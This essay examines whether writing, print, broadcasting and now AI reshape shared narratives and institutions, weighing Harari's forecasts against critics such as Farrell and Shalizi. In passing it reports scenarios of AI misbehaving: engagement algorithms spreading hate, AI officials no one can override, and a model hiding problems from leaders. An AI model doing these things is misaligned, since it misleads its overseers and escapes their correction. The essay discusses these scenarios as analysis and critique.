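# Have information technologies reshaped shared stories and institutions, and what does that imply for AI?

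## Shared stories, institutions and what it means for a medium to change them

Large societies depend on cooperation between strangers. A shopkeeper takes a banknote from someone he doesn't know, and a defendant obeys a judge she has never met. Shared narratives and institutions help make this possible. A shared narrative is a story or belief that many people hold, know that others hold, and use to guide what they do together. An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles, such as a court, a church or money, that works because people expect each other to follow it. Both depend on communication, so both might change when people acquire a new medium, meaning a technology for recording, copying or sending information.

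Historians have long asked whether writing, print and broadcasting reshaped shared stories and institutions. The question extended to AI once computers could handle language. Developers train a language model, a type of AI system, on large amounts of text, mostly by having it repeatedly predict the next piece of a passage. The model then produces new text in reply to what someone gives it. It can draft a sermon, summarise a contract or argue with a voter, and it composes each reply afresh. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, who counts money and nations among humanity's "stories", expects such systems to take over making them. Whether this fear is sensible depends partly on what money and nations are.

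### Money and other institutional facts

The idea that people make such things by convention is old. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Ontology* (2018), David Hume extended it to money, government, justice and promises in 1740. The best-known modern version comes from the American philosopher John Searle, in *Human Social Reality and Language*. A knife cuts because of its shape and hardness, whatever anyone thinks of it, but a twenty-euro note can buy lunch only because people collectively accept it as having a certain status. Searle calls a function that depends on such acceptance a status function. Its general form is "X counts as Y in context C".

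Searle admits that the formula looks too simple to explain a civilisation, but it can be applied to its own results. Certain noises count as a sentence, uttering the sentence counts as making a promise, the promise counts as a contract, and a contract of the right sort counts as getting married. The formula also applies across connected institutions. When an employer pays a salary into a bank and the state taxes it, the employer, the bank and the tax all depend on acceptance too. Facts that depend on acceptance in this way are institutional facts. They matter because they give people powers, such as rights, duties and permissions, and therefore reasons to act whatever they feel like doing. For example, a man who has promised to give a lecture has a reason to give it even if he would rather visit a museum.

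People use language to create institutions. A chair adjourns a meeting by saying that it is adjourned, and officials make American banknotes legal tender by printing on them that they are. Searle holds that representations of the same kind then maintain the status, which is why the Russian revolutionaries cared so much that people should call each other "comrade". He argues that a tribe without money could still have a language, but that it could hardly have money without one. If he is right, a technology that produces language produces what people use to build institutions. That does not mean it will change any of them, since the words have no institutional effect until people accept them.

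Records complicate Searle's early account, in which status attaches to a physical object, even if only a blip on a computer disk. In an exchange with Searle, *The Construction of Social Reality* (2003), the philosopher Barry Smith objected that nobody can spend a blip, which merely represents money. Searle says much the same in a later lecture, where he argues that most money has no physical existence and that the bank just keeps a representation of how much each customer has. A bank balance therefore consists almost entirely of the record.

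Philosophers still dispute whether acceptance has to be collective. Tieffenbach (2010), in *Searle and Menger on Money*, discusses a counter-example from the economist Carl Menger, who argued that a currency emerges without any joint decision as traders each look for goods they can easily pass on. Francesco Guala has criticised collective-acceptance theories more broadly, and Mäkelä, Hakli and Amadae, in *Understanding Institutions without Collective Acceptance?*, defend a version of Searle's theory against his criticism. The dispute matters little for questions about media, since on either view a trader takes a note because she expects the next person to take it.

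### Why institutions are not fictions

The philosopher Amie Thomasson, in *Social Entities*, gives good reasons not to call money a fiction, even though it exists because people accept it. Nobody can get out of debt by ceasing to believe in it. Whole societies can also be mistaken about their own institutions. A recession continues even if politicians refuse to accept that there is one, and a country can be in recession even if nobody there has the concept. Thomasson also borrows a case from legend, in which a people accept the rule that whoever pulls the sword from the stone is king. If a passing foreigner pulls it out unseen, they have a king without knowing it.

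Thomasson adopts Searle's distinction between two senses of "objective". Money is subjective in its mode of existence, because it would not exist without minds. Judgments about money can still be objective, because their truth does not depend on how anyone feels about the matter. For example, someone who drives after the authorities have suspended his licence is driving illegally even if he refuses to believe it is suspended.

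Stories still matter here, but in a narrower way. People often justify an institution with a story about its origin, such as that God appointed the king. Even if the story is false, the man is still king, because his subjects accept him as king. Calling institutions "fictions" confuses the story with the office. A new medium might discredit the story without ending the office, if people find another reason to obey. When acceptance itself fails, the consequences are real, such as hyperinflation in the case of money and revolution in the case of a president (Leezenberg, 2011).

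### Common knowledge and the decision to join

Acceptance therefore involves guessing what other people will do, while they are guessing too. In *Rational Ritual*, the game theorist Michael Chwe (2001) built a theory of public ceremonies on this. It concerns coordination problems, in which each person wants to take part in something only if others do. In a free-rider problem, by contrast, each person would rather leave the work to others, whatever the others do. Solving a free-rider problem takes new incentives, such as fines, but solving a coordination problem may take only the right kind of information.

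In Chwe's example, two colleagues on a crowded bus, separated by other passengers, hear a friend on the pavement shout an invitation to come for a drink. Each wants to get off only if the other does. If one of them is unsure whether the other heard, he stays on. Even if he sees her look up and knows she heard, he may stay on, because she may not know that he heard, and in that case she will not get off. If they make eye contact, both can get off, because the invitation is now common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows of it, everyone knows that everyone knows, and so on without end. The philosopher David Lewis gave the first full analysis of the idea in 1969, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge*.

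A little arithmetic shows why this matters for media. Suppose the residents of a town are each deciding whether to go to the square and demand that the mayor resign. Anyone who goes gains 3 if enough others come and loses 1 if too few do. Staying at home brings 0. Write *p* for the chance, as one resident judges it, that enough others will come. Her expected gain from going is

3*p* − 1 × (1 − *p*) = 4*p* − 1,

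which is above zero exactly when *p* is above 1/4. With a gain of *G* and a loss of *L*, the threshold is *L*/(*G* + *L*). She may detest the mayor and still, quite sensibly, stay in.

Now an organiser puts a leaflet through her door. She thinks there is a 0.5 chance that enough other houses got one. But the people in those houses don't know who else got one either, so she puts the chance that enough of them would risk going at only 0.4. That makes *p* 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, and her expected gain from going −0.2. If the organiser instead reads out the same words over a loudspeaker on market day, she is 0.9 sure that enough people heard. Since those people also know that others heard, she puts the chance that enough of them will come at 0.6. That makes *p* 0.54 and her expected gain 1.16, so she goes. The figures are only illustrative, but they show how a change of medium can change her decision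 even when the wording and the grievance stay the same.

Her decision depends mostly on her guesses about other people's guesses. If the leaflets did reach every house and she alone found this out, each neighbour's *p* would still be 0.2 and they would all stay at home. Her own *p* would then fall to roughly zero, so knowing more would make her less willing to go. A broadcast doesn't guarantee a turnout either. If everyone expects everyone else to be too frightened, the loudspeaker doesn't change *p*, and a public announcement that yesterday's crowd was tiny would lower it.

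Chwe gives real examples of this contrast. In the 1996 Republican primary, callers working for Bob Dole's campaign telephoned more than ten thousand Iowa voters to attack a rival's tax plan, and a spokesperson defended the calls by saying they mirrored the campaign's television commercials. Even if the content matched, a voter who took a call had little idea who else had received one, whereas anyone watching a commercial knows that others are watching. Egyptian governments also seem to have understood this difference. After an attempt to raise the price of bread in 1977 set off major riots, later governments gradually shrank the loaf or quietly mixed in cheaper flour. Each customer could notice these changes without knowing how many others had.

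Experiments suggest that people do not have to think through endless layers of "she knows that he knows" to treat something as common knowledge. Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014), in *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, had participants choose between working alone for a sure profit and working with a partner for a larger one that depended on the partner making the same choice. More of them took the risk when a loudspeaker had announced the payoffs than when a messenger had told both partners, or when each had learned of them separately. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, looked for the mental shortcut people use. In one study, 57 people watched cartoons of two security guards who both see a coffee spill, and then judged a sentence with eighteen layers of knowing about knowing. When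 the guards had seen the spill in plain view of each other, 89.5% agreed that the layers could go on indefinitely, compared with 17.5% when each guard had watched from a hiding place.

The samples are small, but the pattern fits the theory, with people taking a plainly public event as grounds for assuming as many layers of "I know that you know" as they need. The 17.5% were wrong, and *The Curse of Shared Knowledge* (2020) uses a coordination game to make the related point that intuitions about common knowledge can mislead. Certainty isn't necessary, however. *Beyond unison*, an article on joint music-making, notes from the formal literature that people behave in much the same way when everyone thinks the fact very probable, thinks it very probable that everyone else does, and so on.

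### Four ways a medium might matter

Anyone who claims that a medium changed an institution should explain how. The obvious candidate is cheaper copying, which puts the same words in front of more people, though the leaflet example shows that those people may still not know about each other. Language models don't fit this explanation neatly. A printing press copies a text that someone has already written, while a model also reduces the work of writing one and can give every reader a different version.

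Wider reach means getting a message to more people, or to people further away, but it creates common knowledge only where the audience has some sense of its own size. An emailed party invitation reaches the same people whether they are listed openly or blind-copied, but only the open list lets them see who else is invited. Advertisers appear to pay for this awareness. Chwe finds that popular television programmes can charge more *per viewer*, and that the companies most willing to pay are those selling things people want more when others have them too. Benedict Anderson's account of nations as "imagined communities" similarly relies on newspaper readers being aware of millions of fellow readers.

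More durable records work differently because they don't need a large audience. Searle points out that an obligation created today can fall due many years from now. Among friends, memory may be enough to enforce it. Between strangers, or after the parties have died, someone has to be able to produce the document, and a bank balance hardly exists apart from its record.

A medium can also change who may speak. Declarations work only when certain people make them, so a heckler can't adjourn a meeting the way the chair can. Addressing the public is a similar power, and rulers guard it. Chwe observes that censors concentrate on mass meetings, publications, flags and even graffiti, where people not only get the message but also learn what others have seen. A medium that lets new people address the public can therefore unsettle an authority even if it makes copying no cheaper.

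### How strong a causal claim

If, in the town example, the crowd comes and the mayor resigns, one person might claim that the loudspeaker was necessary because there would have been no crowd without it. Another might call it a contributory cause, which made the outcome more likely or larger but was not enough to produce it alone. A third might claim that the form of the medium determined the result, so that any town with a loudspeaker would eventually have got rid of its mayor.

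The arithmetic supports only the claim that the loudspeaker contributed. It need not have been necessary, since church bells might have raised *p* just as well. Nor would it always be sufficient. If police brutality raises the loss from 1 to 4, the threshold rises to 4/7, or about 0.57, and a resident whose *p* is 0.54 stays at home despite the loudspeaker.

The claims also need different evidence. A single town that got its crowd without a loudspeaker refutes the claim that loudspeakers are always necessary, though one may still have been necessary in a particular town. To show that a medium determines an outcome, a researcher would have to find the same outcome in societies that share the medium but otherwise have little in common. To show that it contributes, a researcher has to compare places with and without the medium that are alike in other respects. Such places are hard to find because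 those that adopt a medium early are seldom typical. Daniel Chandler notes in *Technological or Media Determinism*, for example, that the effects of literacy on how people think are very hard to separate from the effects of schooling.

Technological determinism is the view that a technology's own properties largely fix its social effects. Chandler traces the term to the economist Thorstein Veblen and reports that many sociologists now use it as a term of abuse. He mainly objects that determinists pick out one cause where many interact, and that they treat "print" or "the computer" as if each had a single character, when the same machine serves quite different purposes in different places. Medium theory, a milder, related view, holds that a medium's most significant effects come from its intrinsic properties. Potts (2008) describes how critics on the left responded that society shapes technology,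 though he thinks digital networks give reason to reconsider medium theory.

These objections are strong against the claim that a medium determines social change, but much weaker against the claim that it contributes to it. Chandler says that nobody can isolate a single cause of a social process and prove that it is the primary one. That may well be true, but a researcher can estimate how much a medium contributed without proving that it was the main cause.

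Writers move from the modest claim to the strong one without noticing, and AI makes this easy to do. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) discusses "AI could wipe out the working class", a video lecture that US senator Bernie Sanders released in October 2025. Sanders never mentions technological determinism, but his title makes AI the agent and leaves out the employers who would have to buy it and the legislators who could set terms.

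## Harari's argument that AI will take over the making of shared stories

Yuval Noah Harari took his doctorate at Oxford in medieval and early modern military history. He became famous for *Sapiens* (2011), which explains human dominance by our ability to get large numbers of strangers to believe the same stories. Since 2023 he has applied that idea to AI, in an essay for The Economist, in his book *Nexus* (2024) and in a long run of talks and interviews in 2026. The examples change, but the argument keeps roughly the same steps:

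1. Strangers cooperate on a large scale because they share stories, and the laws, religions and currencies that go with them.
2. Stories, laws, scriptures and most money consist of language or other symbols.
3. AI can now use language, and will soon use it better than people do. It can also compose new stories as well as copy old ones.
4. Whoever handles words best will take over whatever consists of words.
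5. AI will therefore take over the stories and institutions that hold societies together.

The first three steps all appear in Harari's 2023 essay, *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, which traces human rights to storytelling and lawmaking, gods to myths and scriptures, and the value of money to the stories that bankers, finance ministers and "cryptocurrency gurus" tell about it. He put the fourth step most bluntly at the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026. According to dig.watch's transcript, *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026), he told the audience that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI" and applied this to law, books and religion in turn. Without the fourth step, the first three show only that AI could influence shared stories, as a gifted novelist might, not that it will take charge of them.

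### What he thinks is new about AI

Harari accepts that printing and radio mattered, but he says they "never created new cultural ideas of their own". In *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, an interview about *Nexus*, he says AI differs from these technologies because it is an agent rather than a tool. The inventor of a printing press still decides what to print, whereas an AI can start to make that decision itself.

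In 新浪网's *尤瓦尔·赫拉利最新演讲* (2026), a Chinese transcript of a lecture he gave at Oxford, Harari counts a machine as an agent if it makes its own decisions, learns things its makers don't know and changes in ways they could not foresee. It does not have to be conscious. A coffee machine that makes an espresso at the push of a button fails this test. One that has watched its owner for weeks and has her espresso ready comes closer, and if it offers her a drink of its own invention the next day, it passes. He admits that nobody sells such a machine. His real-world example, in Jiménez Barca's interview *Yuval Noah Harari* (2026), is AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the world Go champion in 2016 with a new way of playing.

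He expects AI to begin by imitating human culture and then move further from it every year. Followers of QAnon, an American conspiracy movement, pore over anonymous online messages, and the 2023 essay describes a possible successor in which AI writes the messages. It also suggests that people might consult a single AI "oracle" instead of newspapers and search engines. *The rise of AI agents*, a summary of *Nexus*, describes the structural change behind these scenarios: until now information has passed between people, or between people and documents, but in future much of it will pass from computers to people or between computers.

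### Myth, bureaucracy and the trade-off between truth and order

According to Reason's *The Fantastical Scenarios of Yuval Noah Harari*, a hostile review, Harari argues in *Nexus* that a modern society needs both myth and bureaucracy to hold it together. His favourite example is the atom bomb. A brilliant physicist cannot build one alone, because she needs miners, engineers and farmers, most of whom she will never meet. An ideology gives these people a reason to take part. Bureaucracy lets them rely on each other, because accountants, bankers and officials make it safe to deal with strangers.

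Harari also uses the bomb to show why he thinks truth and order conflict. A society needs some truth, because the bomb will not explode if the physics is wrong, but the myth that motivates the miners need not be true. Fiction is also easier to produce than truth and can be made simpler and more flattering. An accurate account of why Rome fell takes years of studying Latin and archaeology and may please nobody, while anyone can make up a false one that people like. Harari concludes that order usually matters more than truth in keeping people together, and that experts in ideology usually give orders to experts in physics. He therefore rejects the "naïve view" that more information leads to more truth. He thinks truth needs institutions, such as universities, newspapers and courts, that do the work of finding it.

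*Reason* objects that Harari makes institutions that reward scepticism and innovation sound more alike than they are. *Nexus* credits science to such institutions, but a faculty of moral philosophers can reward both without making the progress a biology department makes. The objection is fair, but it doesn't undermine Harari's main claim, because such institutions may be necessary for finding the truth even if many of them never find any.

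In 2026 Harari shifted his emphasis from myth to bureaucracy. *Bureaucracy is AI's habitat (Yuval Noah Harari)* (Neely, 2026) reports his argument in Milan that every intelligence depends on a habitat, and that AI's is bureaucracy. He was replying to people who are reassured that an AI alone in the wilderness could not mine ore or build itself an army of machines. A banker who cannot use an axe can still clear a forest by writing documents and moving them through a financial system. Harari calls AI a born bureaucrat because it can remember every law and every transaction, which no lawyer or accountant can do. He expects that within a few years millions of AI officials will decide on loans, university places and prison terms.

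Harari expects banks to be among the first institutions to hand control to AI. K-News' *Харари* (2026) reports that he argued in Prague in November that a human banker forgets things, sleeps and takes holidays, and that competition will force banks and governments to give AI more and more control. According to El Mostrador's *Harari y la inteligencia artificial* (2026), he agrees with Elon Musk that money will disappear within ten years. He also fears that people will stop trusting each other and trust only algorithms, while AIs learn to trust other AIs and form banks and churches that no human understands.

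These are forecasts, and Harari offers little evidence for their timing. But his argument about bureaucracy is better than the one about stories in one respect, because it doesn't require AI to persuade anyone. If an AI turns down a mortgage application, the applicant doesn't get the loan, whether or not they believe anything the AI writes.

### The historical cases

The publisher's description, Penguin Random House's *Nexus*, lists the canonisation of the Bible, early modern witch-hunts, Stalinism, Nazism and present-day populism among the book's subjects. These are the cases, from the book and the talks around it, that Harari uses most directly:

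| Case | What Harari takes from it |
|---|---|
| Portraits of Jesus | Nobody knows what he looked like, yet his image and story have united billions of people |
| The Roman Republic | Its information network was too weak to sustain democracy across an empire |
| Early modern witch-hunts | Printing spread false beliefs along with true ones |
| The Soviet Union | Officials at the centre could not process all the information sent to them, and nobody could correct their mistakes |
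| Roman emperors | Powerful subordinates overthrew or manipulated dozens of them, so a dictator should fear an AI deputy |
| Vortigern, a king of the Britons | He hired Anglo-Saxon mercenaries to fight his enemies, and they took the country |
| Social media algorithms | Companies told them to increase engagement, and they did it by spreading hate, fear and greed |

Most of these cases concern the first premise, that large societies depend on shared information. They offer little support for his forecast of what will happen when a machine composes that information, because he also insists that nothing like AI has existed before. Social media algorithms are the exception because he considers them primitive AI. Vortigern's mercenaries could make their own decisions, but they were also armed, and Harari himself calls the tale part myth.

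The Roman case has drawn the most specific criticism. Harari attributes the fall of the Republic to inadequate information networks. Reason replies that he leaves out ordinary political causes, such as thwarted land reform and brinkmanship, and that the Republic collapsed partly because its networks were strong. Julius Caesar spent nine years fighting in Gaul and needed voters at home to remember him, so he wrote his *Commentaries* quickly and had them rushed to Rome, where people probably recited them to large audiences. Good communications helped him become dictator.

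Reason partly grants the best reply, which is that Harari sometimes claims only that the Republic could not have supported a mass democracy across the whole empire. That claim is compatible with Caesar's success, because a courier can carry one man's reports to a crowd in Rome without enabling farmers in Spain to question him or vote on his command. But this weaker claim does not explain why the Republic fell. Caesar also had legions, so fame at most contributed to his dictatorship, and the public recitals are only "likely" to have happened. The example still shows that better communication can damage a republic, which fits Harari's doubts about the naïve view of information but is hard to reconcile with his explanation of Rome.

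Other historians criticize Harari's general method. Daniel Immerwahr (2024), in *Yuval Noah Harari's Apocalyptic Vision*, a review for The Atlantic, likens him to Silicon Valley's ideal chatbot, which "boils all of history down to bullet points". The Week quotes Immerwahr on Harari's "taste for provocative simplifications", and Ferguson (2025), in *The Doom Nexus*, blames the book's alarmism on shallow scholarship. In the extracts in Book Marks' *Nexus*, Immerwahr also calls the book an "arresting vision" of how AI could turn catastrophic, but he questions whether such a broad view helps anyone see how to prevent it.

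Harari could answer that a warning can be useful before anyone has worked out the details, and that he does make proposals. He wants governments to require safety checks before companies release powerful AI systems, as they do for medicines, and to require AI to disclose that it is AI. The magazine Reason calls these remedies strangely muted compared with the disaster he describes. The disclosure rule also illustrates Immerwahr's worry. It would help a voter who thinks she is arguing online with a person, but would do nothing about a loan officer that everyone already knows is an AI.

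### Kissinger, Schmidt and Huttenlocher on knowledge without understanding

Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state, compared AI with printing before Harari's essay appeared. In *How the Enlightenment Ends*, he described the printing press as the technology that most altered modern history, because it allowed the search for empirical knowledge to displace religious doctrine. He then wrote an Atlantic essay, quoted in *The synthesizers in charge* (2019), with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and the computer scientist Daniel Huttenlocher. They thought the challenge of absorbing AI had no precedent, and that the closest parallel was the transition from the medieval to the modern period.

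The three returned to the comparison in *ChatGPT Heralds an Intellectual Revolution*, a February 2023 essay in The Wall Street Journal. They wrote that printing let scholars share findings and replicate each other's work, so knowledge grew in steps that anyone could test and teach. A language model, they argued, by contrast distils a huge body of text into an answer, and because nobody can retrace how it got there, people gain knowledge without gaining understanding.

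This concern is about people's grounds for believing something, whereas Harari worries more about who composes it. The political fears are similar, though. The essay predicts that a few companies and states will control the best models. It also suggests that an apparently all-knowing instrument might revive "mystic religiosity" and obedience to an authority whose reasoning its subjects cannot follow, which raises the question of what would become of democracy. Harari has a similar fear about finance. At Davos, he said that horses can see a buyer hand over shiny coins for them but cannot understand money, and that in ten years people may understand the financial system just as poorly.

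The title of *Stop it! The printing press did not create the Enlightenment* (2023), a blog post responding to an interview with Schmidt, states the obvious historical objection. Gutenberg's Bible dates from about 1455, more than two centuries before the Enlightenment, so printing cannot have been enough to produce it. The three could reasonably say instead that printing made the Enlightenment more likely, but that is weaker than their statement that the spread of information "generated the scientific method". Their point about AI does not depend on this history, because a doctor who cannot check a diagnosis has the same problem whatever caused the Enlightenment.

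### Do stories hold societies together, and can AI write them?

Harari's first premise is too strong when applied to money. He says that stories give money its value, but people can trade with banknotes without believing any story about them, as long as they expect each other to accept them. Still, talk can change expectations quickly, as when a rumour starts a run on a bank. If "stories" includes everything people say that affects what they expect of each other, the premise is plausible, but it then covers much that nobody would call a myth.

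The claim that AI commands language looks better supported than it did in 2023. In Prague, Harari could point to systems that produce new mathematical proofs, so it is hard to argue that AI can only repeat what people have already written. In *HARARI'S 2030s*, the philosopher Slavoj Žižek (2026) asks instead whether a language without any speaking subject still functions as language. This is a serious question for promises, since a promise has to bind somebody, but it matters less for scriptures. QAnon's followers revered and interpreted messages from a writer they could not identify, and a machine could in principle have written them.

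AI could produce a new story without making it a shared one. A model that gives each reader a separate reply may leave millions of people holding the same beliefs without knowing that others hold them too. As the leaflets in the town example show, such beliefs can do little to help people coordinate. Harari's oracle would avoid this problem only if people consulted the same one, got much the same answer and knew that others had too. He describes both intimate, personalised persuasion and a universal oracle, but the two would have nearly opposite effects on what a society holds in common.

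The *Reason* reviewer also doubts that AI would convince many people. QAnon appeals to some of the Americans already inclined to believe wild conspiracy theories, and in the reviewer's view Harari leaps from this to the claim that almost everyone would find AI ideologies compelling. The reviewer thinks beliefs are much harder to change than that, and experiments with language models now provide evidence on the question. Harari can reply that a story may do damage without convincing a majority, and he concedes in *Nexus*, in a passage the review quotes, that some of his scenarios are "wild speculations". His argument about bureaucracy also doesn't depend on AI persuading anyone.

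### Does skill with words bring control?

The fact that something is made of words doesn't mean that whoever handles words best will take it over. Speechwriters often handle words better than the presidents who employ them, but they don't become president as a result. Similarly, a law student's judgment has no legal effect even if it is better written than the judge's. The judge can send a man to prison, however bad his reasoning, because he holds an office, police and prison guards will carry out his order, and most people accept that the court may decide. A legal system includes these people and their willingness to act, as well as the words of its statutes.

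Harari's argument seems easier to make for religion. He says that Judaism gives ultimate authority to words in books, and that people have authority in it only because they learn those words. But in a famous story from the Talmud, Judaism's central collection of rabbinic law and debate, Rabbi Eliezer argues alone against his colleagues and wins the support of several miracles and finally of a voice from heaven. The others overrule him anyway, on the ground that the law is "not in heaven" and the majority decides. Rabbis might likewise overrule an AI that knew every Jewish book. Much of religious life also consists of things people do together, such as fasting or burying their dead, and a better text can't replace taking part in them.

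Harari anticipates part of this in the Oxford lecture, where he raises the objection that law and religion cannot be reduced to words. He quotes both the Bible's "the Word was made flesh" and the *Tao Te Ching* on truths that words cannot express. He answers that the old tension between letter and spirit will become one between AI and humans, and that our place will depend on what we keep beyond words. In The Nerve's *Yuval Noah Harari on the threat of AI* (2026), he asks religious people, "what am I beyond the words?" This treats what lies beyond words as private feeling or wisdom, whereas a judge's authority comes from other people's acceptance and from the state's power to enforce it.

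Harari has a better answer in his remarks on legal persons, which are entities with legal rights such as owning property and suing. Companies have that status, and so do some rivers in New Zealand and some gods in India. He argues that this has been safe until now because human executives or trustees made the decisions for them. An AI could make those decisions itself. If a legislature allowed it, an AI could run a company with no human shareholders or managers, which would give it institutional authority as well as skill with language.

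Officials can hand decisions over to AI in practice, even without new laws. Neely, a governance adviser, finds Harari's forecasts speculative but accepts that once an organisation connects a system's outputs to money, permissions and decisions, the system has institutional power, whatever anyone calls it. A bank manager may still sign every refusal, but her signature is a formality if she always follows the recommendation on her screen.

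The premise then becomes that AI gains control of an institution to the extent that the people who hold power in it let AI's outputs take effect. This is more plausible than the claim that words belong to whoever uses them best, and it makes the outcome depend on human choices, as Harari often says it does. He told the Davos audience that leaders must decide whether to recognise AI as a legal person, and in the *Nexus* interview he said that "nothing is deterministic", which is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI will take over everything made of words.

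People may also refuse to delegate tasks to AI even when they could. Irene Tracey, the neuroscientist who chaired the Davos session, noted that people still watch human sprinters although machines are faster, and said she would value Harari's books above an AI's. Harari asked in return whether she would follow a sympathetic human financial adviser or an AI with no life story but better advice. Most people would presumably take the better advice. But his example does not settle what will happen to courts, because someone on trial may want to be judged by another person, whereas an investor wants a return.

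Neely and Harari disagree about whether people can take back a decision after delegating it to AI. Neely thinks organisations can design for this by keeping audit trails, a route of appeal and a named person with authority to override the system. Harari doubts that this will work at scale. He says nobody could simply switch off all of the billions of AI officials spread through hospitals, schools and armies, and nobody can usefully overrule a financial system that no human understands. Yet he also remarked in Prague that even the heads of banks such as JP Morgan did not fully understand their own credit instruments in the last global financial crisis. That example shows how dangerous it can be not to understand a system, but also that people can lose track of one long before AI runs it, and without anyone else taking control of it.

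## The argument that AI is a new social technology, like print, markets and bureaucracy

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Science, 2025), political scientist Henry Farrell, psychologist Alison Gopnik, statistician Cosma Shalizi and sociologist James Evans put large AI models in the same class as writing, print, markets, bureaucracies and representative democracy. They see a language model as a way for people to use what other people have written, so they think printing and radio are good guides to AI. Harari thinks they are poor guides, because a press cannot decide what to print. Farrell and his colleagues advise anyone worried about AI to study what these earlier technologies did instead of imagining superintelligent machines.

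Proponents of this argument use two terms for technologies like print, markets and bureaucracy. A cultural technology changes how people pass on what they know and believe. Shalizi (2025) points out that an idea must take some outward form, such as speech or a diagram, to get from one mind to another, and that writing, printing and sound recording changed this step. A social technology reorganises relations between people, often strangers, as a market does when it connects growers with shoppers. A reader who commented on Farrell's newsletter post *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025) complained that the authors give no evidence for classing models with print and no reason for leaving out the steam engine. Shalizi's definition excludes the steam engine, which changed how people lived but which nobody uses to pass on a recipe or a creed. The complaint about evidence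 is harder to answer, and the authors' case rests mainly on how all these technologies summarise information.

### How prices, elections and statistics summarise what people know

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued that prices let people coordinate without understanding the economy. Suppose frost ruins part of Brazil's coffee crop. Growers know what they have lost and exporters know what is in their warehouses, but nobody has all the information. With less to sell, they ask for more money, and the price rises. A café owner in Oslo who never hears about the frost orders less, as the shortage requires, just because she sees the new price. But she can't tell from the price whether the cause was frost, a strike or a new fashion for coffee, and some facts, such as the carbon emitted in shipping the beans, may never affect it.

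An election similarly reduces people's opinions to a simple result. Each voter may have views on fifty questions but marks one name. Officials count the marks, and the country gets a government everyone can identify. The count leaves out how strongly people feel, so a candidate whom 51 voters in 100 mildly prefer wins by the same margin even if the other 49 dread her. To calculate gross domestic product (GDP), statisticians collect figures on what people and firms produce, sort them into categories and add them up. A finance minister can use the total to compare this year with last, but it doesn't show who got the money or how much unpaid work people did at home.

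Farrell and colleagues call such summaries "lossy" because they keep only some of the details, and the rest can't be recovered from them. The summaries are useful because they leave so much out, but the omissions can be dangerous. Before 2008, for example, central bankers watched a few key variables and paid little attention to the housing market, where instability was building.

Farrell and Shalizi developed the argument in *AI as Social Technology*, a May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University. They argue that summaries create winners and losers, using an example from the historian William Cronon. Nineteenth-century Chicago merchants summarised the quality of grain by sorting it into a few grades, so that buyers across the country could order it without inspecting it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the top grade requires a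 quality score of 60 and sells for $1.00 a bushel, while the grade below sells for 90 cents. A farmer whose wheat scores 58 gets 90 cents, and one whose wheat scores 64 gets $1.00. The owner of the grain elevator buys both bushels for $1.90, mixes them into two that score 61, and sells those for $2.00. Farmers felt robbed, but they found it hard to organise against a system that looked technical and had a bias that was difficult to explain.

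### What a language model summarises

On this account, a language model summarises written culture, much as a price summarises the market for coffee. Training produces a compressed version of the patterns in an enormous body of text. Farrell and colleagues call the result a "lossy JPEG", borrowing the writer Ted Chiang's comparison to an image format that saves space by discarding fine detail. Unlike a library catalogue, this summary can generate new text. Someone who asks for help with a cover letter gets one built from patterns in thousands of earlier applicants' letters and shaped by people whom developers paid to rate the model's answers. Farrell and colleagues therefore describe the applicant as dealing with all those people through a machine, even if she feels she is talking only to the machine.

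Markets, elections and AI models all compress information, but this comparison leaves out two things that matter for shared stories and institutions. First, prices and election results are usually public. A café owner knows that her competitors face the same coffee price, and a defeated candidate knows that everyone has heard the result, whereas a chatbot user sees only her own answer. Second, an election result makes someone president under the constitution, which an opinion poll cannot do even if it summarises the same voters' views more accurately. A model's output, like a poll, has no such effect until an institution decides to act on it.

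### Whether models make culture more alike or more divided

Farrell and colleagues leave this question open and describe an older disagreement about markets and bureaucracies. The sociologist Max Weber feared they would make life deadeningly uniform as calculation and procedure took over. John Stuart Mill, the philosopher and economist, expected trade to bring people into contact with other ways of life and make them less inclined to fight.

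Weber's fear fits the way developers train models, which is to reward good performance on average. Suppose that 950 of every 1,000 requests are routine and 50 are unusual. One version of a model handles 90% of the routine requests and 60% of the unusual ones well, for a total of 885 (855 + 30). Another handles 94% of the routine requests well but only 20% of the unusual ones, for a total of 903 (893 + 10). The second version scores higher even though it handles most unusual requests badly. If everyone relies on it, uncommon ideas may gradually receive less attention.

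Mill's hope depends more on how models are designed. Farrell and colleagues suggest that developers could build groups of models with different perspectives that debate each other, or use models to find connections between distant fields. But Mill's merchant knew he was dealing with a foreigner, while someone who reads a model's blend of many authors may never notice that they disagreed. To provide the contact Mill had in mind, a model would have to show who holds which view.

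The authors offer no measurements on either side, but other researchers have begun to measure how much more alike people's writing becomes when they use models. Even strong convergence would not by itself give people a shared narrative, because they might not know they agreed.

### Why Farrell and Shalizi doubt that AI will replace bureaucracy

Farrell and Shalizi argue that the memory Harari admires in AI is only a small part of what an official needs. Officials often pursue aims that cannot be measured on a common scale. In the first half of the twentieth century, for example, the US Work Projects Administration had to choose between spending that would revive the economy and immediate help for the unemployed. A computer can search for the best way to reach a specified goal, but it cannot discover how much recovery is worth how much relief. Farrell and Shalizi conclude that such choices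 are political.

They also expect AI to mishandle cases that the rules did not foresee. An official who meets such a case may come to understand the policy better, whereas an algorithm is liable to apply its old categories, perhaps with great confidence. Subordinates will also adapt to how they are judged. When Chinese leaders judged provincial officials by GDP growth, the officials learned to manipulate the figures. If the leaders rely on a language model's reports instead, officials can fill the files it reads with flattering documents.

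The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also describes something like Harari's oracle. An official might ask a model how a national strategy applies to ball-bearing factories, even if no leader had considered them. Farrell and Shalizi think this could help a large organisation coordinate, but warn that the model might give two officials quite different answers because they phrased the question differently. If its developers had trained it to avoid embarrassing subjects, it could also hide problems from the leaders.

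These are good reasons to expect an AI bureaucracy to work badly in some areas, but weaker reasons to expect that nobody will build one. Human officials also choose between relief and recovery when there is no correct answer. A government could hand that choice to a machine and accept the results. Harari's forecast requires only that governments hand over such choices, however well or badly the machines make them.

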